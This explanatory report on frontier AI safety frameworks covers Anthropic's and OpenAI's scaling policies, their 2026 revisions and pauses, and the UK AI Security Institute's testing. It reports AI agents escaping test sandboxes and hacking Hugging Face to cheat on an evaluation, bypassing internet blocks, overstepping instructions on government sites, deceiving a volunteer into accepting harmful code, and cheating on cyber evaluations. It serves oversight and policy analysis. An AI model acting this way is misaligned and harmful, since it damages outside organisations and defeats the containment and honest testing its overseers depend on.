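*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. It argues that admitting constraints is better than keeping promises that a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other companies may use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

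| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals can show strong safety measures |
| Future safeguards | A required standard for each level, largely undefined from ASL-4 up | Goals for the company, and stricter recommendations for the industry |
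| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which discloses that redactions exist |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | A full public review if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the published report leaves out important information |

The risk reports are probably the best part of the new version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out an eight-claim argument about the danger that a model might sabotage high-stakes work. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that the misbehaviour the company already knows about would do little harm. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Readers can dispute a particular claim, which they can't do when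 a company states only that a model is below a threshold.

Anthropic now publishes its goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and grades its own progress. Some goals were easy, such as launching ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic had done by early April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a harder goal, set in February, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

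Company executives still make the decisions. Staff experts draft each risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

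Later revisions in 2026 strengthened the trust somewhat. Since April, it has been able to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. The July revision, however, required less openness inside the company. Anthropic must now show the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Most staff see a lightly redacted version.

### Mythos Preview, a restriction without a threshold

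In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't cover that danger. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation supports Anthropic's caution, since a model that turns flaws into working attacks is most dangerous while many systems remain unpatched. The uncertainty about finding flaws matters more for Glasswing, because defenders must find a flaw before they can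 fix it. Mythos Preview was the first model to get through a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute.

The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Version 3.4 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, and the changelog records no such threshold being added or removed after the February rewrite. But a revision that took effect on 2 April had made explicit that Anthropic could pause development or release whenever it saw fit. Anthropic used that freedom cautiously in the Mythos decision, at some commercial cost, though the same freedom would have allowed it to release the model.

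### A threshold crossed in advance

The threshold for automated AI research caused the most trouble. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further. Double the rate means two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

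Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined a private version of that report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to base a decision on that difference.

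On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress. Counting it is sensible, since a company that waits for proof will get it only after the research has sped up. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic's redactions had kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, so outsiders lacked the evidence to judge the claim.

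Once the threshold is met, Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by models, and test its models' alignment systematically. Even then, it would have to delay only under one of the two conditions about competitors.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) still rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he argued that the industry had to slow down, and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Two days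 after the pause, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so it had not yet added the pause to its rules.

### How the form spread

Other companies had adopted similar policies long before Anthropic rewrote its own. In autumn 2023, while preparing an international summit on AI safety, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including any on "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* presented the company's September policy and described the commitment to pause as perhaps its most notable feature. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May.

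Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies under the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not.

Google DeepMind's framework is based on "critical capability levels," which Google applied to Gemini 3 Pro's hacking skills. To set a level, the company traces the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.0 has levels for misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment. The misuse levels include harmful manipulation, which most of the other policies leave out.

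The three companies' thresholds for biological weapons are similar in substance but use different baselines. Anthropic asks whether a model significantly helps people who have basic training. OpenAI asks whether it gives a novice "meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google asks whether it adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline is a strength because if companies compared each model with chatbots already on sale, every release could look like a small step while the total risk kept growing. But none of the three companies defines its key terms numerically, which leaves as much room for judgement as Google's hacking test did.

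METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
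| Full elicitation during tests | 7 |

Nearly all the companies promise safeguards, but fewer promise to stop or to make sure that their tests find a model's real limits. These figures slightly overstate the companies' commitments because METR counted an element whether the wording was firm or loose. For example, it counted xAI's thresholds, which xAI says only that it "may utilize". METR also has some stake in the policies' success because it originally proposed such policies, but it reprints the relevant passages so readers can check the count.

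### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published a stricter assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted each company to state how much risk it would accept, in terms of probability and severity, and then to specify what measurable standard of protection it must meet when a measurable sign of danger reaches a certain level. They thought a company that couldn't meet the standard should stop.

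Scores on this measure were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the group's best practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
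| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Companies have the weakest excuse there, because any large company knows how to appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of a model escaping control. Only Anthropic described an executive risk role in detail, scoring 75% on that criterion against a median of zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

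Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not listed in advance. Stelling and colleagues also found that many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Companies had weakened some commitments over time without a clear justification. The researchers concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for companies' own planning than as promises that outsiders could hold them to.

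The graders assessed documents, so the percentages are too low for a company that does more than it writes down and too high for one that ignores its own policy. The graders checked whether a commitment was present without rating its quality, and the scoring required judgement. The standard came from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the grading. Nuclear plants had decades to develop such practices, and a score of 34% against their standard doesn't mean that a company is a third as safe as a nuclear plant. Comparisons between companies are more informative, as is the peer ceiling, which reflects commitments that at least one AI company had already made.

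Anthropic replaced the top-scoring policy two months later. On the same criteria, the new version would probably score higher on outside review and explaining its reasoning about risk, but lower on specifying safeguards in advance and committing to stop.

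## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the containment failures of 2026

OpenAI published its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. The framework limited which models the company could release and which it could keep developing. No OpenAI model reached the limit on development for more than two and a half years. In the summer of 2026, the company's models broke out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. A few weeks later, OpenAI concluded that its next model might be dangerous even before release.

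### Four risks and two scores

The framework assigned testing to a Preparedness team, which would also forecast later models' abilities and report monthly to the company's leaders and board. The team tracked four risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated each one low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model rated medium for persuasion could write something about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, while one rated critical could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI described these thresholds as speculative.

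The team used the same tests to score each model twice for each risk, once without safeguards and once with them. The tests without safeguards included copies of the model fine-tuned for the misuse in question. OpenAI could release a model only if every score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if all of those scores were high or lower. The team would repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, whereas Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests.

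OpenAI included a hypothetical case to show how this would work. In it, the team discovers a better way to prompt models and forecasts that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The chief executive agrees, and the company stops training the model until it has adequate safeguards and an outside auditor has confirmed them. A similar case arose in 2026, but with far less warning.

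### The 2025 revision

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers fewer risks and gives more detail about safeguards.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
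| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or lower with safeguards | A halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible |
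| Emergency drills | At least yearly | Lower priority, in favour of continuous red teaming |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much lower, at double the normal pace.

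OpenAI also stopped measuring safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. It didn't explain the flaw, but one problem is that a model may refuse a standard question and still answer a more cleverly worded one. Staff must now test each safeguard separately. For instance, to check a claim that monitoring will catch malicious users in time, they might have red teamers pose as such users and count how many the monitors miss.

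A model passes from test to release in five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the results. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.
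3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how well those protections work.
4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger protections.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The board may reverse it.

The group's power is limited because OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one year at a time and can make decisions without it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised OpenAI's external testing but urged the company to stop letting its leaders override the group. This change would matter most when a launch is urgent and the evidence is unclear, since a clear danger would probably persuade the chief executive to delay anyway.

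The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A rival's release is therefore not enough on its own to justify an adjustment, though OpenAI itself decides whether the added risk is acceptable under the first condition.

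The removal of persuasion drew the most criticism. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would deal with manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, and thought many of the problems needed a response from society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts this argument for ordinary propaganda but not for a model that could persuade almost anyone of anything. The criticism is fair, because a company that stops measuring an ability is less likely to notice when it becomes dangerous. OpenAI could have kept the top risk level for persuasion without tracking every misleading advert.

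### Less time for testing

Four days before OpenAI published the revision, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing time. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Windows Central recalled an earlier report on GPT-4o's launch in 2024, in which a source said that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

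When reporters asked about the cuts, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new framework. In it, the company says that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep up and occasional deep dives to check that those tests are still valid.

This is a reasonable answer for known dangers but not for unknown ones. A team that has already built a good test can rerun it quickly, and some of GPT-4's six months of testing probably went into inventing tests. But a person familiar with that testing said that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months, so a week of testing would have missed them, however well the automated tests worked.

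Outside testers had similar complaints in July 2026. Some told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that developers now gave them days instead of weeks for testing. Researchers often shared one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

### The Hugging Face incident

The worst failures of that summer happened while OpenAI was still testing models or using them internally, so more time before release would not have prevented them. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When some staff began using it, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions. It then let staff use the model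 again on a limited basis.

A day later, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident in which two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation, according to Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

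The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model that OpenAI had not released. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says they also compromised parts of the company's own research systems. At the end of July, the Thai government's computer security team, ThaiCERT, reported in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) that OpenAI had found more victims than it first disclosed, including customers' systems hosted by other AI infrastructure companies. Outside investigators later examined the incident, and the European Commission asked OpenAI how it contains its models.

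OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. This is good practice in a capability test, but it leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone else. The better a test draws out a model's abilities, the harder that isolation is to maintain. ARC's researchers had argued in 2023 that testing whether GPT-4 could escape was much less risky than releasing it, but by 2026 the test itself could cause the harm.

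OpenAI had partly foreseen this in its 2025 framework. It warned that a model with High hacking ability, if it could also act for long periods without direction, might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, leaving OpenAI less able to track every other risk. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that from December 2025 the company assumed new models could be that dangerous. However, the framework required protection against a misaligned model at this level only for "large-scale internal deployment". A hacking test on a few models doesn't clearly count as large-scale deployment, although it gives them the opportunity and a reason to attack something.

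eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed cases in which models had accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations.

### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, whereas in the hypothetical 2023 scenario they had six months' notice.

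A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company promised to slow work on Astra and told the White House it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

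On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. The pause applied to reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* adds that the largest planned run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and the company restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

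It is unclear how much the framework contributed to the pause. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it said the pause followed that incident and gave it time to strengthen its training systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. If so, the break-in probably led OpenAI to stop the training, and the threshold did more to prolong the hold on larger runs. This matters for judging the framework because a company with no written policy might also stop work after its models had attacked someone.

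The framework also left OpenAI to decide what counted as adequate. As of April 2025, the company had not written a standard for Critical safeguards and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It therefore set the new requirements, judged that it had met them and restarted the run, all within a few weeks. Anthropic had also put off defining its highest levels, but it dropped its promise to stop before any model had triggered that promise.

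OpenAI's response caused delays, and monitoring increased the computing power needed for development by about 20%, according to eWeek. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) gave a more critical account, pointing out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic maintained at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, but about three months later it paused the release of its new advanced models.

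### The second pause

The stricter controls soon failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) describes experimental models that bypassed a block on internet access and reached outside services.

News of the pause came out together with another set of incidents. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, a third-party evaluator, reported that agents apparently from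 OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

These incidents did much less damage than the one in July, but the September escape arguably reflects worse on OpenAI's containment, because the company had spent August improving its isolation and monitoring and knew what kind of failure it was trying to prevent. But OpenAI halted training before anyone reported serious harm, which suggests that it had become quicker to stop. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

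### Safety before release

OpenAI used the second pause to argue for a new requirement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases like those for aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

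A safety case for Astra would be harder to write than one for an older model. The 2025 framework lists several claims that could show misalignment won't lead to harm. The simplest is that the model can't carry out harmful tasks by itself, which is hard to argue for a model with Critical hacking ability. The others are that the model has good values, follows instructions, works under effective oversight, or lacks the access needed to do harm. The July incident is evidence against all of these for the models involved, and the September escape is further evidence against relying on restricted access. A convincing case would probably need several of these claims to hold independently, so that a single failure would not cause a disaster.

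OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out what the company now does at each stage:

- **Research.** Frontier models train in isolated environments without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models constantly look for ways out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
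- **Internal deployment.** OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors how it behaves when staff use it.
- **External deployment.** The company adds protections against misuse and misalignment among a much larger number of users.

A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI has also changed what it measures. Its *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

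This is a large change in the purpose of testing. Testing a model before release is based on the assumption that it can do little harm until customers have it, so a company can safely train, test and use it internally in the meantime. That assumption was fair for a chatbot that only answered questions, but not for a model that can run programs, look for weaknesses in a network and work for hours without supervision. The first training run that gives such a model access to tools may be as dangerous as its launch, and testing its hacking ability may be even more dangerous.

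In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had already proposed testing models before internal use. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to assess internal risks before staff used a model widely, rather than afterwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complied with new laws, applied its risk assessments mainly to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI seems to have needed a serious accident before it made the earlier checks routine.

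Earlier testing is also much harder for outsiders to see. People notice when a model is released without a system card, but companies usually don't disclose when they decide to continue a training run or give a model to staff. Outside testers also tend to arrive shortly before launch. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want third-party testing to take place during training. Companies would have to give testers access much sooner, and they are under little pressure to do so.

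## The UK AI Security Institute and the institutes modelled on it

A government has more influence than a nonprofit when it asks a company for early access to a model. The UK was the first country to use that influence systematically. In November 2023 it founded the world's first state-backed body for testing advanced AI, now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). But AISI still tests by invitation, as METR and Apollo do, because no British law requires companies to give it access to their models.

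### From taskforce to laboratory

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government had set up earlier in 2023 with an initial £100 million. According to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a few days before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described a research body whose findings would inform regulation. The institute would gather evidence on the most capable systems, including open ones, so that nobody would be "caught off guard by progress at the frontier".

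The trade association techUK (2024) noted that several AI companies committed around the time of the summit to letting governments evaluate their models. By early February 2024, AISI had hired 23 researchers, recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and begun testing models before release. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* listed 66 contributors at the end of 2025. The institute pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

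On 14 February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, and interprets the change as a move away from reliable and ethical AI towards fighting AI-based crime. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers not builders* also describes a narrower remit that puts security ahead of algorithmic bias and freedom of speech.

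AISI's research seems to have changed less than its name. Its founding mandate had already covered both safety and security. After February 2025, it still studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people and whether they flatter their users. It also continued to test whether models might evade human control, a risk that has little to do with ordinary crime.

### Choosing models and running tests

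AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains how the institute works. The institute picks models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with the computing power used in training as a rough guide. AISI conceded that this could miss other dangerous systems. A small model specialised in biology is a likely example, and by October 2026 the institute was studying such models separately.

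AISI tests models before and after release. Ideally, it would also test a model whenever the risk might have grown, for example when a model still in training overtakes the best existing one, when a developer connects a released model to web search, or when outsiders find a new way to get better performance from it.

There is little time before a release, so AISI planned three tiers of testing:

1. **Light.** Automated tests cover many subjects within a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. They give only low confidence that staff have seen the best the model can do.
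2. **Standard.** If the light tests suggest a relevant increase in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks on custom elicitation, new attacks on the safeguards and some expert red teaming.
3. **Elevated.** After a large jump or a worrying result, full expert red teaming and sometimes studies with human participants take several weeks.

Testing in tiers is a sensible way to ration staff time, but if the quick first test makes a dangerous model look harmless, nobody runs the slow one. AISI acknowledged that it didn't know how well results at one tier predict results at the next. Its later work gives some reason for concern. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent could use changed which tasks it solved, and even how fast frontier models appeared to be improving.

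AISI does not certify models as safe, so a published AISI test is not an approval of the model. It considers the science too young for certification and says its tests provide only a snapshot of a model's abilities and weaknesses. This contradicts Raconteur's suggestion that AISI can give models a "trusted vendor" stamp, much as a standards body does for power tools.

Outside critics have also questioned the methods. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* cites Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who argued in 2024 that red teaming and benchmarks are easy to manipulate. AISI responds by keeping some of its methods and detailed results secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass. This probably helps prevent manipulation, but it also makes the tests harder for other researchers to check.

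The fullest results therefore go to developers, who can fix what AISI finds, and to officials. According to AISI's *About*, the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments. It has also written directly to the Prime Minister, whose office published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November 2026.

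### Inspect

AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software it released in May 2024. Researchers can use it to set up a multi-step test, run it repeatedly on different models, score the answers and keep a full log. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

Apollo Research abandoned its own system after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other governments also use Inspect, according to AISI. In June 2026, AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which explains the less visible parts of a testing laboratory, such as where to run untrusted code and how to track calls to a model.

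Shared software makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, and a new institute doesn't have to start from nothing. But a fault in Inspect could affect several supposedly independent evaluators at once. The main code has more than 240 contributors, so somebody would probably notice most such faults. Still, agreement between two institutes that use the same tool is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

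### Joint tests with the United States

In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. AISI reported joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

The two governments later worked together on safeguards as well. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave them tools and non-public details of their safeguards, and AISI said this access improved its evaluations. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI, the successor to the original US institute, published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

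### Two years of results

For its first two years, AISI mostly published findings on one model or one method at a time. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 brought together results from tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. Staff normally ran each task ten times per model and tracked the best result so far.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | Just over 10% solved (early 2024) | 50% solved |
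| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | 42% solved |
| Skills needed for self-replication | 5% success (2023) | 60% success |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts (2022) | Up to 60% above experts |

The biology figures are relative to people with doctorates, who scored only 38% because AISI had made the questions hard. A model 60% above them would score about 61%. AISI also found that models could be up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which is closer to real misuse than a written exam is.

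AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete by themselves doubled roughly every eight months. It used METR's method but relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take. By May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

Experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards against certain malicious requests as they had needed for a model released six months earlier, but AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Models could also underperform when told to, though AISI had no evidence at that point that any did so spontaneously.

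AISI chose not to compare particular models or companies in the report. This may make companies more willing to cooperate, and policymakers don't need model or company names to see how fast abilities are growing. But readers can't use the report to check the accuracy of a developer's system card, and that check is one of the main things an independent tester could offer the public.

Some of the findings went out of date within months. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* noted that models still struggled with realistic hacking challenges that required success at several stages in a row. AISI tests this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent works through step by step. Claude Mythos Preview completed one in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed.

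### The incident of July 2026

AISI's cyber tests were also becoming more dangerous to run. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes how agents working on a hacking challenge had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get a volunteer to accept harmful code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

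The exercise compared two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Agents overstepped in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave like this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. It isn't certain whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

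OpenAI's models had escaped, but AISI had given these agents internet access on purpose, so that they would have the tools a human attacker has. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI had judged this setup acceptable for weaker models and didn't reconsider soon enough. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days because AISI relied on general security monitoring instead of watching each test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

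AISI wrote that it hadn't expected behaviour of this kind or severity, but it had some warning. A week earlier, it had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in April an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was testing it. Neither finding predicted that an agent would try to deceive strangers, but both were reasons to doubt that an agent with an open internet connection would keep to its task.

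The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume after three changes:

- **Internet access.** Staff must now justify giving agents access, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach.
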